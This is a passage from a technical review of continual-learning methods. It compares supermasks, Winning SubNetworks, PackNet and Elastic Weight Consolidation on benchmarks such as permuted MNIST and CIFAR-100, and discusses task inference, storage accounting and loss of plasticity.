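In the two-output layer above, equal mixing halves every weight. The input (3, 1) then gives outputs of 1 and 2, probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and an entropy of 0.58. The slope of the entropy is 0.39 for mask A and −0.79 for mask B. The procedure therefore picks mask B, because mask B's own outputs, −1 and 3, are further apart than mask A's, 3 and 1. If the input came from task A, both the choice of mask and the answer would be wrong.

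A slower procedure computes the same slopes, discards the half of the masks that look least promising, spreads the coefficients equally over the rest, and repeats until one mask is left. For 2,500 tasks this takes about 12 rounds. It makes fewer mistakes when tasks are similar, because the discarded masks no longer interfere with the mixture.

### Extra output neurons

Task inference improves if the last layer has more outputs than there are classes. No training example has an extra output as its label, so training on each task lowers these outputs. Mask j should therefore keep them low on an image from task j, while the other masks were trained to do so only on images from their own tasks.

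Wortsman and colleagues built an alternative to entropy on this idea:

G = log Σ_v exp(y_v)

The y_v are the outputs before the softmax, and only the extra ones contribute to the gradient. For those outputs, the gradient of G equals that of the training loss, so the program can compute it without knowing the correct label. "Supermasks in Superposition" explains why one step can be enough by analyzing a single layer. Training switches on weights that tend to lower the loss on the task's own images, so their effects add up on those images. Under an unrelated mask, the effects of positive and negative weights cancel on average. The argument assumes that a mask learned for one task is statistically independent of another task's images.

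The extra outputs made a large difference in a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units that had learned 250 permuted-MNIST tasks. Using a separate network for each task gave 96.6 per cent accuracy.

| Outputs (10 real, the rest extra) | Accuracy using entropy (%) | Accuracy using G (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.0 | 88.2 |
| 100 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| 200 | 95.7 | 95.9 |

### 2,500 permutations of MNIST

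The largest experiment used a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 500 outputs, about 315,000 weights in total. It learned 2,500 shuffles of the MNIST pixels, with 1,000 batches of 128 images for each. Wortsman and colleagues replaced edge-popup's top k per cent with a simpler, faster rule that keeps every weight with a positive score. At test time the network received one image at a time and had to identify both the digit and the shuffle, a choice among 25,000 possibilities.

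With the one-step procedure, the method was 93.45 per cent accurate after all 2,500 tasks, compared with 94.71 per cent when each task had its own network. Accuracy after 500 tasks had been 93.49 per cent, so adding 2,000 more shuffles lowered it by only 0.04 percentage points. Both penalties do far worse when the task has to be inferred, even with only ten shuffles.

The weights occupy little more than a megabyte, but 2,500 masks at one bit per weight need almost 100 megabytes. The system is therefore closer to 2,500 compact models that share a set of random weights than to a single network. Each model is stored as a mask 1/32 the size of a network with ordinary 32-bit weights.

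Rotated-digit tasks are harder to tell apart. On 36 rotations in steps of 10 degrees, the method averaged 96.1 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 for separate networks. But here it used the halving procedure, which did better than the one-step procedure, and 128 images known to come from the same task.

### Learning without task labels

The slopes can also reveal that a task is new. If no stored mask suits the current data, no coefficient should stand out. The program converts the values of −∂H/∂α_i into shares that add up to 1, and creates a new mask if

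k × (largest share) < 1 + ε

With ε = 0.125 and 100 masks, this means the largest share is below 1.125 per cent, whereas equal shares would be 1 per cent each.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the 2,500-shuffle experiment without signalling to the program when the task changed. Every 100 batches, the program either continued with an existing mask or started another. Accuracy was still 93.45 per cent after 2,000 tasks but fell to 92.54 per cent at the end, when the program reached its limit of 2,500 masks. It had presumably used more than one mask for some tasks. Reusing an old mask for a new task would be a worse mistake, because training that mask on the new data could make the program forget the old task.

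Another variant stores all the masks in a fixed-size Hopfield network, a memory that holds patterns as low points of an energy function. The network's size grows with the square of the mask's length, so this version masks units instead of individual weights. To recover a mask, the program starts from the average of the stored masks and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower both the energy and the output entropy. On split MNIST this took about 30 steps, each with 64 images from the same task, and accuracy averaged 97.4 per cent over 20 runs. Split MNIST has only five tasks, and five masks are too few to show how many a fixed-size memory can hold.

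### When the wrong mask wins

The stored masks remain intact as tasks are added, but a system that picks the wrong mask still fails, as it would if it had forgotten the task. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that their task inference fails on harder and less uniform problems because networks are poorly calibrated. A calibrated network that reports 90 per cent confidence is right 90 per cent of the time. A network can be calibrated on its own task and still be overconfident on others. If a mask was trained only on cats and dogs, the network using it must divide all its probability between those two classes even when the image shows a truck, and nothing in training discourages it from assigning nearly all the probability to one class.

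Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, trained supermasks on several class-incremental benchmarks and tested them on single images. Running every mask and taking the largest output overall worked better than the one-step procedure, with 62.6 per cent accuracy against 50.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy (%) | Split MNIST, 5 tasks | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks |
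|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task given | 99.6 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| Task inferred | 70.1 | 62.4 | 44.6 | 34.7 |

The difference between the rows is the share of images that the right mask would have classified correctly but for which another mask gave a more confident prediction. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, it is 43 per cent of all images. Dividing the same 100 classes into 20 tasks makes each task easier but adds ten more masks that can make confident but wrong predictions, and accuracy without labels drops by another ten points.

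Supermasks scored 93 per cent on permuted MNIST with 2,500 shuffles to choose from, but 70 per cent on split MNIST, which has five pairs of ordinary digits. The split MNIST result comes from Kim and colleagues, who used a different network and a different way of choosing the mask. The entropy method needs the wrong masks to give uncertain outputs. They do so on permuted MNIST, because an image shuffled one way is like noise for a mask trained on another shuffle. On split MNIST, a 7 resembles a 1 closely enough for the mask trained on 0 and 1 to give a confident output. Permuted MNIST shows that the method can store thousands of tasks, but it is close to a best case for telling them apart.

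### Recognising foreign inputs

Kim and colleagues split the problem into two factors. The probability of a class is the probability of its task times the probability of the class within that task:

P(class) = P(task) × P(class | task)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total loss is the loss from choosing the task plus the loss from choosing within it. They also prove that a system chooses the task well if and only if each task's model is good at recognising images unlike anything in its training data, a problem known as out-of-distribution detection.

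They therefore combined supermasks with CSI, an existing detection method. CSI trains the network to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. It also rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the rotated copies as extra classes, which gives the network practice with images that resemble the task's images but don't belong to the task. At test time, CSI averages the outputs for all four rotations.

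| Accuracy with CSI (%) | Split MNIST, 5 tasks | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task given | 99.0 | 98.7 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| Task inferred | 80.7 | 86.0 | 65.1 | 60.2 |

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy rose by 20.5 points. About 5 points came from better classification within each task and the other 15 from fewer wrong masks. Wrong masks still caused errors on 28 per cent of the images. The improvement required 700 passes over each task's images, and CIFAR-10 alone took more than 18 hours on one graphics processor.

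Corrections that need less computation improved accuracy much less. ODIN, which softens a trained network's probabilities and slightly alters the input, raised the accuracy of plain supermasks from 44.6 to 46.7 per cent on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Kim and colleagues also tried rescaling and shifting each task's outputs to make them comparable, which required storing some old examples. Combined with CSI, this added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from individual images that the wrong mask scores too highly, since a constant correction for each task would have fixed a mask that was overconfident on every image.

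Later systems that attach small trainable modules to a pretrained network must also choose which module to use. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) still selects the task with the lowest entropy, but uses auxiliary classifiers to do so. *Pruned Adaptation Modules* (2026) selects the most confident module. *CKAA* (2025) blends several modules in proportion to their confidence, so that a wrong first guess does less harm.

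## Winning SubNetworks

Supermasks in Superposition prevents forgetting by leaving every weight at its random starting value, which lowers accuracy on harder tasks. Winning SubNetworks also trains the weights, but freezes each one once a finished task depends on it.

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. They called such subnetworks winning tickets. The usual way to find one is to train the network, remove some weights and retrain, repeating the process several times.

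Repeating that search for every task would take a lot of computation. Kang, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks*, proposed finding each task's subnetwork and training its weights at the same time. An extended version, *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), adds masks with values between 0 and 1 and reports results on more benchmarks.

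### Training weights and scores together

Each weight has a score, as in edge-popup, and the network uses only the c per cent of weights with the highest scores in each layer. The method also keeps an accumulated mask, M, which marks every weight that any finished task uses.

1. Before the first task, give every weight a random value and a random score, and set M₀ to all zeros.
2. For each batch of task t, form the mask m_t from the top c per cent of scores in each layer and compute the loss L(θ ⊙ m_t).
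3. Update the weights, but only those that no earlier task uses:

   θ ← θ − η(∂L/∂θ ⊙ (1 − M_{t−1}))

4. Update all the scores, with the same straight-through estimator as edge-popup:

   s ← s − η ∂L/∂s

5. When training on the task ends, store m_t and set M_t = M_{t−1} ∨ m_t, where ∨ gives 1 if either entry is 1.

The gradient in step 3 is already zero for any weight that the current mask switches off. A weight therefore changes only if the current mask includes it and no earlier task's mask does.

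In a layer of ten weights with c = 30 per cent, each task uses three weights. Task 1 might end with weights 2, 5 and 9, for example.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1's mask, m₁ (also M₁) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free to change in task 2, 1 − M₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 2's final mask, m₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
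| Accumulated mask, M₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Task 2 starts with task 1's final scores, so its first mask again selects weights 2, 5 and 9. All three are frozen, and at first only the scores in this layer can change. As training continues, weights 4 and 7 score higher than 5 and 9 and replace them in the mask. Suppose weight 2 is 0.8, weight 4 is −0.3, and both have a gradient of 0.5 on one batch. With η = 0.1, weight 2 stays at 0.8 because its entry in 1 − M₁ is 0, while weight 4 moves to −0.35.

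Weight 8 might enter the mask for a few batches and then drop out. Its value would have changed, but a later task can still train it because no stored mask includes it. After task 2, applying m₁ switches on weights 2, 5 and 9 with the values they had at the end of task 1, so the layer computes the same function as it did then. A third task could use all ten weights but change only 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10.

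The guarantee against forgetting covers only the weights that the mask freezes. The experiments used Adam, whose momentum could keep changing a frozen weight after its gradient became zero, unless the program cleared the momentum between tasks. Kang and colleagues report a backward transfer of exactly zero, so they must have avoided this problem.

### PackNet and Piggyback

Mallya and Lazebnik's *PackNet* (2018) had already given each task its own trained weights within one network. The method trains on a task, removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, fine-tunes the rest and freezes them. It then trains the removed weights on the next task. Vitalab's *PackNet* (2018), a short summary of the method, gives pruning rates of 50 and 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, the first task keeps a quarter of the weights, the second keeps a quarter of the remainder (18.75 per cent of the total), and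 so on. Mallya and Lazebnik added three fine-grained classification tasks to an image network pretrained on ImageNet and got accuracies close to those of separate networks.

In PackNet, the subnetwork for a new task includes all the weights from earlier tasks. Kang and colleagues argue that this biases the new task toward old features that may not suit it. PackNet's use of magnitude also hinders selective reuse, because a frozen weight's magnitude never changes and so cannot reflect how useful the weight is for a new task. With a separate score, the weight can stay fixed while its score falls, and the new mask can then exclude it. *PackNet* ends by proposing to train weights and masks jointly, which is what Winning SubNetworks does.

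*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a mask for each task, which adds one bit of storage per weight per task. *Supermasks in Superposition* also trains only masks, but its fixed weights are random.

| | Starting weights | Weights trained for a new task | Earlier weights in the new subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Pretrained | Those freed by pruning | All of them |
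| Piggyback | Pretrained | None | Any that the new mask keeps |
| Supermasks in Superposition | Random | None | Any that the new mask keeps |
| Winning SubNetworks | Random | Unfrozen weights in the mask | Any that the new mask keeps |

Winning SubNetworks also keeps a single set of scores across all tasks, whereas Supermasks in Superposition needs a separate set for each task, as Kang and colleagues explain. Sharing the scores makes successive masks likely to overlap.

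### How much of the network the tasks use

If ten tasks each use 10 per cent of the weights, together they could use from 10 per cent (identical masks) to 100 per cent (no overlap). If the masks were independent, the probability that a given weight is in none of them would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the tasks would together use about 65 per cent of the weights.

On ten permuted-MNIST tasks at c = 10 per cent, Kang and colleagues report a capacity of 40.41 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with 65 per cent, because it includes storage for the masks. They define capacity as

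capacity = (share of weights used by any task) + (1 − α)T/32

Here T is the number of tasks, and α is the fraction of mask storage saved by compression, about 0.78. An uncompressed mask takes 1/32 as much storage as the network's weights. Ten compressed masks therefore add 0.22 × 10/32, or 6.9 per cent, which leaves 33.5 per cent for the weights, about half of what independent masks would use.

The same subtraction gives the share of weights used at other values of c, assuming that the 78 per cent saving applies throughout.

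| c (%) | Accuracy (%) | Reported capacity (%) | Weights used (%) | Weights used if masks were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.84 | 19.87 | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 95.65 | 26.49 | 19.6 | 40.1 |
| 10 | 96.14 | 40.41 | 33.5 | 65.1 |
| 30 | 96.41 | 77.73 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 50 | 96.24 | 98.10 | 91.2 | 99.9 |

At c = 10 per cent, three tasks share each used weight on average, and about three-quarters of the weights in each later mask come from earlier tasks. The overlap is far greater on Omniglot rotation, a sequence of 100 handwritten-character recognition tasks. There, at c = 5 per cent, the masks take up 68.75 of the reported 79.85 per cent, so all 100 tasks together use about 11 per cent of the weights. Masks chosen independently would together use more than 99 per cent.

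Overlap does not prove that the old weights help, since each task starts from the previous task's mask and may keep much of it. Kang and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, by switching off the reused weights in finished subnetworks. Accuracy dropped severely, most of all when they switched off reused weights in the first layer. The subnetworks depend on these weights, but removing a large part of almost any trained network would lower its accuracy. A stronger test would compare these subnetworks with ones that could not reuse any weights.

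The masks compress because many weights share the same pattern of use across tasks. Kang and colleagues combine the masks of seven tasks, which gives each weight a string of seven bits. A weight used only in the second and fifth tasks has the string 0100100. Huffman coding then compresses the strings without losing information by assigning shorter codes to more common ones. A common string such as 0000000, for a weight that no task uses, may need one bit instead of seven.

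However, the saving must depend on c. Ten independent masks could shrink by at most 53 per cent at c = 10 per cent, and not at all at c = 50 per cent. A saving of 78 per cent therefore requires the masks to overlap heavily, and is probably too optimistic for the denser masks.

The comparison with other methods also depends on this compression. PackNet's reported capacity on permuted MNIST is 96.38 per cent, which is exactly 65.13 per cent for weights plus 31.25 per cent for ten uncompressed masks. PackNet could store a single task number per weight instead of ten masks, because each weight is trained for one task and then used in all later ones. For ten tasks, that number takes four bits, which would lower the total to 77.6 per cent. For the 100 Omniglot tasks, it takes seven bits, which would lower the reported total from 399 per cent to about 109 per cent.

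The storage figure for supermasks on permuted MNIST, 122.89 per cent, also appears to include uncompressed masks, plus 91.6 per cent for random weights. Since those weights need almost no storage, the real total is about 31 per cent, less than Winning SubNetworks needs at c = 10 per cent. Much of the reported storage advantage of Winning SubNetworks therefore comes from how Kang and colleagues counted storage. Supermasks were also slightly more accurate (96.31 against 96.14 per cent).

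Later work has reduced the storage further. In *TinySubNets*, Pietroń, Faber and colleagues (2024) criticise methods of this kind for using the same sparsity in every layer and storing only one value per weight. Their method lets sparsity vary between layers and replaces 32-bit weights with short codes, usually of four bits. On permuted MNIST without replay, it reached 96.63 per cent accuracy with a capacity of 22.65 per cent, while Winning SubNetworks reached 96.41 per cent with a capacity of 77.73 per cent. The figures for Winning SubNetworks match the published ones, so they are not an independent replication, and they come from its most accurate setting rather than its most compact.

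### Accuracy on small networks

Kang and colleagues supplied the task identity during both training and testing and gave each task its own output layer. All the results are therefore task-incremental, the easiest of the three settings. The "five datasets" sequence combines CIFAR-10 and MNIST with datasets of house numbers, clothing, and letters in different typefaces. Each Omniglot task has 12 characters and includes rotated copies of the images.

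| | Permuted MNIST | Five datasets | Omniglot rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Network | Two hidden layers of 100 units | ResNet-18 with a third of the usual feature maps | LeNet variant, two convolutional layers and two dense layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units |
| Plain sequential training | 78.22% | 80.06% | 44.48% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 92.01% | 88.64% | 68.66% |
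| PackNet | 96.37% | 92.81% | 30.70% |
| Supermasks | 96.31% | 93.28% | 58.14% |
| Winning SubNetworks, best c | 96.41% (c = 30%) | 93.41% (c = 50%) | 87.28% (c = 5%) |
| Separate network for each task | 97.37% | 93.44% | 82.13% |
| Joint training | 96.70% | 91.54% | 81.23% |

On the first two sequences, Winning SubNetworks scores only about 0.1 points higher than supermasks, which is no more than the variation between runs. It leads only with the best of the six values of c, and the other five scored below supermasks on both sequences. Tasks in these sequences have little in common, apart from the ten digits in permuted MNIST, so there may be few useful features to share.

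On Omniglot, by contrast, every value of c gave an accuracy of at least 79 per cent, so Winning SubNetworks leads supermasks by more than 20 points whichever value is chosen. Neither method can forget when the task is known, so the gap must reflect how well each method learned the tasks in the first place. Kang and colleagues suggest that characters share circles, curves and straight lines, so weights trained on earlier characters help with later ones. Supermasks can select only from random weights, which are never trained on such shapes.

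Some of the Omniglot comparisons are less reliable than they appear. Kang and colleagues took the figures for Elastic Weight Consolidation and separate networks from an earlier paper instead of running the methods themselves, so differences in tuning or procedure may account for part of the 19-point gap with Elastic Weight Consolidation. PackNet scored 14 points below plain sequential training despite forgetting nothing, which suggests that its settings were poor. It could train only 2 per cent of the remaining free weights on each task, so by the hundredth task it had less than 0.3 per cent of the network to train.

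Winning SubNetworks also beat supermasks and PackNet by a wide margin on TinyImageNet. On 40 tasks of five classes each, a network with four convolutional and three dense layers reached 71.96 per cent accuracy with Winning SubNetworks at c = 10 per cent, compared with 59.60 for supermasks, 55.46 for PackNet and 77.10 for joint training. On CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 tasks of related classes, Winning SubNetworks and supermasks scored about the same, at 61.79 and 61.70 per cent, so shared features alone don't guarantee a gain over supermasks.

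The 2023 paper gives two accuracies for ten random CIFAR-100 tasks at c = 50 per cent, 76.38 and 77.46 per cent. A new run in a later paper, *Continual Learning* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), scored 77.67 per cent. Supermasks scored 75.47 per cent, lower than all three Winning SubNetworks figures. The new runs scored 61.58 per cent on the related CIFAR-100 classes and 69.88 per cent on TinyImageNet, close to the earlier results at the same c.

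That paper also tested the method without task labels, inferring the task from output entropy, as is done with supermasks. Accuracy was 94.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, compared with 91.9 per cent for joint training. It was 46.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 in five tasks, compared with 70.1 per cent, and 19.0 per cent on TinyImageNet in ten tasks, compared with 59.8 per cent.

Winning SubNetworks took 6.3 hours to train on the Omniglot sequence using one graphics processor, somewhat less than the other two subnetwork methods, supermasks (6.9 hours) and PackNet (7.3 hours). However, each task permanently freezes more weights, so a long enough sequence of tasks can leave none to train.

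### Soft subnetworks

A subnetwork can overfit when a new task has only a few examples. For this case, Kang and colleagues replaced the zeros in the mask with random numbers between 0 and 1. The top c per cent of weights, called the major part, keep a mask value of 1, and the rest are called the minor part.

Soft masks have been tested on few-shot class-incremental learning. In the test, the network first learns 60 classes from many images, then adds five classes at a time from five images each. The program finds one soft mask during the first stage and keeps it. Afterwards it freezes the major weights and trains only some of the minor ones, multiplying each weight's update by its mask value. It needs no task label because it assigns each image to the class whose average internal representation is nearest to the image's own.

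Unlike the original method, this one allows forgetting, because every later stage changes the same minor weights. On miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with c = 80 per cent ended at 50.5 per cent accuracy with a soft mask and 45.7 with a binary one. But the soft version was already 6.9 points ahead after the first stage, before any few-shot training, so that lead did not come from less overfitting to the new classes. With a different division of the classes, its lead grew from 0.7 to 1.6 points. This is better evidence that soft masks help in the later stages, though the effect is small.

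In the task-incremental tests, Kang and colleagues also softened the trained binary masks by replacing their zeros with random numbers of at most 0.001. Accuracy hardly changed, but they report much better forward transfer, defined as accuracy on a task before training on it minus the accuracy of a random network. Forward transfer on Omniglot reached 56.5 points, which implies about 65 per cent accuracy on 12 characters the network had never seen. An untrained output layer cannot match new characters to the right outputs, so the test probably used a mask or output layer already trained on the task.

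## The trade-off between stability and plasticity

Each of the four methods gives something up for stability. Elastic Weight Consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence restrict how far the weights can move. Winning SubNetworks uses up a limited supply of free weights. Supermasks in Superposition leaves every weight untrained and stores a separate mask for each task.

### Choosing the penalty strength

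In the two-weight network from the section on Elastic Weight Consolidation, training on task A ends at (1, 1), and A's loss depends mostly on the first weight. Task B's optimum is (0, 3). Changing the penalty strength λ moves the solution between these points.

| λ | Solution (θ₁, θ₂) | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | 5.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 2.98) | 1.45 | 0.13 |
| 1 | (0.91, 2.82) | 0.21 | 0.43 |
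| 10 | (0.99, 2.00) | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 100 | (1.00, 1.18) | 0.002 | 2.15 |

A weak penalty barely hurts performance on B here. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers A's loss by 3.75 and raises B's by only 0.13. Raising it from 1 to 100 lowers A's loss by a further 0.2 but raises B's by 1.72. Almost all of that increase in B's loss comes from the second weight, which has little effect on A's loss.

The penalty in this example is exactly λ times A's loss, so each solution minimises L_B + λL_A. Lowering A's loss by a small amount therefore raises B's loss by λ times as much. No other weights would do better on both tasks, so tuning λ can only lower one loss by raising the other. Poor importance scores make this trade-off worse. The best uniform penalty gave losses of 0.55 and 1.14, both higher than at λ = 1.

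*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks of resistors with trainable conductances. With λ = 1, a penalty weighted by squared gradients reduced forgetting to 0.036, compared with 0.192 for a uniform penalty of the same average strength, but left the loss on task B substantially higher. A comparison at a single λ therefore can't show which penalty is better, because one may just protect the old task more strongly.

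Importance scores help only if some weights matter much less than others. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) examines networks whose hidden units do not specialise during the first task, so the scores cannot identify which weights to protect. In these networks, an Elastic Weight Consolidation penalty of strength 1 prevented both forgetting and further learning, while a strength of one millionth allowed catastrophic forgetting. *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out that Elastic Weight Consolidation has no constraint that preserves plasticity, so a network can forget less by learning less.

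### How penalties build up over many tasks

With more than one old task, the accumulated scores strengthen the penalty even if λ stays the same. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, work out the effect in a simple case that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had also analysed. Each task consists of learning the right answer for one random pattern. The network has M hidden units, and only its output weights change. By task t, each weight's accumulated score is about t/M. Minimising the new error plus the penalty then corrects this fraction of the network's error on the new pattern:

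1 / (1 + t/M) = M / (M + t)

With 100 hidden units, the network corrects 91 per cent of the error on the tenth task, 50 per cent on the hundredth and 9 per cent on the thousandth.

This decline alone doesn't mean the penalty is faulty. In the earlier one-weight example with three tasks, Huszár's penalty moved the weight only a third of the way from its previous value to the new task's optimum, and joint training would have produced the same final weight. When tasks compete for the same weights, each new task must have a smaller share of the influence so that the old tasks can keep theirs.

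How soon this matters depends on the size of the network and how much the tasks have in common. Raghunathan and colleagues trained small networks with Elastic Weight Consolidation, without supplying the task identity. On ten permuted-MNIST tasks, average accuracy was 42 per cent with 12,900 weights, 57 per cent with 26,400 and 73 per cent with 54,900. On five pairs of ordinary digits, accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 per cent across the same range of sizes. On five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with features from a fixed pretrained network, accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent with anything from 82,000 to 1.5 million trainable weights.

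Their own method adds hidden units when the existing ones are both fully used and heavily protected. On a sequence of 50 permutations, it kept more weights free to change than two networks of fixed size, one of which was as large from the start as the grown network became. It also finished with the highest accuracy, though only about 48 per cent.

### When the free weights run out

In Winning SubNetworks, a weight never changes again once a finished task uses it. If each mask keeps a fraction c of the weights and the masks are independent, the fraction of task t's subnetwork that it can still train is

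(1 − c)^(t−1)

With c = 10 per cent, the eleventh task can train 35 per cent of its subnetwork and the fifty-first only 0.5 per cent. With c = 50 per cent, the eleventh task can train 0.1 per cent. Real masks overlap more than independent ones would, so the free weights last longer, but each new task trains fewer weights of its own.

Once every weight is frozen, the program can still learn by changing the scores to select a new combination of weights, as Piggyback does. Its plasticity is then limited to what selection alone can achieve. That may be nearly enough on permuted MNIST, where masks over random weights did about as well as Winning SubNetworks, but such masks did much worse on TinyImageNet. Frozen weights from related tasks may be more useful than random ones, in which case running out of free weights would hurt performance less than the TinyImageNet gap suggests.

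Every new subnetwork in PackNet must include all the old weights, so PackNet cannot adapt to a new task by choosing among them once the free weights run out. Each later task then uses the same features as the one before and can train only its output layer.

Supermasks in Superposition has no such limit, because the mask for its 2,500th task selects from exactly the same random weights as the mask for its first. But because those weights never change, they cannot accumulate knowledge. Even if the first 99 tasks all require detecting a certain curve, the mask for the hundredth must still form a detector from random weights. Earlier tasks can help only by providing better starting scores.

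Winning SubNetworks lets later tasks reuse features trained on earlier ones. But as Raghunathan and colleagues point out about mask methods in general, later tasks cannot refine those features to improve performance on the earlier tasks. Backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, is therefore always zero. A penalty leaves shared weights some freedom to improve, although van de Ven and colleagues note that positive backward transfer has proved especially hard to achieve.

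### Forgetting, rigidity and loss of plasticity

Even without a penalty or frozen weights, a network can become worse at learning. This loss is easy to confuse with the rigidity that those protections cause, because both lower accuracy on new tasks.

| | Which tasks suffer | Cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Old ones | New training changes weights that old tasks need | Test the old tasks again |
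| Rigidity | New ones | A penalty or mask prevents useful changes | Remove the protection and train again |
| Loss of plasticity | New ones | Long training leaves the network itself harder to train | Compare it with a fresh network, both without protection |

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the last of these in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired ImageNet's 1,000 classes to form two-class tasks, with about half a million possible pairs, and trained networks on long sequences of these tasks. They tested the networks on each task right after training on it, so forgetting could not directly lower the scores. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, and with some learning rates they did worse.

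In another experiment, they added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and kept training on the old classes, again to separate plasticity from forgetting. At first the network benefited from its earlier training. By the time it had all 100 classes, it was 5 per cent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Many of its units were inactive almost all the time, and its units' outputs had become less diverse.

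Dohare and colleagues reduced the loss of plasticity with a penalty that pulls all weights toward zero. Their most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values. Abrupt changes of task may also contribute to the loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found a similar decline in image networks and in T5-small, a small language model, but the decline was much smaller when each task changed gradually into the next.

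A network can retain information about a task even after its accuracy on that task has dropped. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) trained networks for ten gradient steps on a few examples of an old task before testing them on it. With five examples, even a network trained without protection against forgetting recovered most of its earlier accuracy. It improved much more on old tasks than on tasks it had never seen, so it was recovering old knowledge as well as learning from the examples.

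### Whether protection makes later learning harder

Inamdar and colleagues used the same procedure to measure plasticity, by testing each network on tasks later in the sequence. On 20-task sequences, a plainly trained network became slightly better at learning future tasks from ten examples. With Elastic Weight Consolidation, accuracy on future tasks fell after the first few tasks. The penalty probably caused this decline, since it did not occur with plain training. The usual measure of plasticity, accuracy on each task after full training on it, was nearly the same for every method and would not have revealed the decline.

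The experiment used a single penalty strength, λ = 10, and did not let old scores decay, so a weaker penalty might do less harm. Inamdar and colleagues also measured how quickly each network improved from one example to the next, relative to its total improvement. By that measure, Elastic Weight Consolidation was among the best methods on randomly grouped CIFAR-100 classes and did not get worse over the sequence. The two findings are compatible because a network can make most of a small improvement quickly.

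These results are evidence of rigidity, but it is less clear whether protection also speeds up the underlying loss of plasticity. In *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) adapted both penalties to a stream of single examples with no signal when the task changes. Their versions pull each weight toward a running average of its past values instead of a fixed anchor. In one test, the pixels of MNIST images were shuffled into a new order every 5,000 examples, about 200 times in all, which made old features useless. Accuracy kept falling with both penalties but held steady with most methods designed to preserve plasticity. Ordinary training with Adam also gets worse on this problem, so the penalties fail to prevent the loss but do not necessarily add to it.

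The results differed when only the labels changed and the images stayed the same, so that old features remained useful. The streaming version of Elastic Weight Consolidation kept improving and was among the best methods, including on a problem with 47 classes of letters and digits where most methods lost plasticity. The streaming version of Synaptic Intelligence got worse on that problem. Protection can therefore help later learning if the protected features are still relevant.

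The values toward which a penalty pulls the weights may also affect plasticity. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) tests L2-Init, a quadratic penalty that pulls weights toward their initial random values to preserve plasticity. Elastic Weight Consolidation also uses a quadratic penalty, but it pulls the weights toward an old task's solution, where the network may already be harder to train.

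### Classes never seen together

How well the penalties work also depends heavily on the setting. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, compared them in all three settings and chose the penalty strengths by grid search. The replay method in the table generates images of earlier tasks and trains the network to reproduce its old output probabilities on them.

| Accuracy (%) | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Permuted MNIST, task-incremental | Permuted MNIST, domain-incremental | Permuted MNIST, class-incremental |
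|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 | 81.79 | 78.51 | 17.26 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 | 94.74 | 94.31 | 25.04 |
| Online Elastic Weight Consolidation | 99.12 | 64.32 | 19.96 | 95.96 | 94.42 | 33.88 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 | 94.75 | 95.33 | 29.31 |
| Generated replay | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 | 97.51 | 97.35 | 96.38 |
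| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 | 97.68 | 97.59 | 97.59 |

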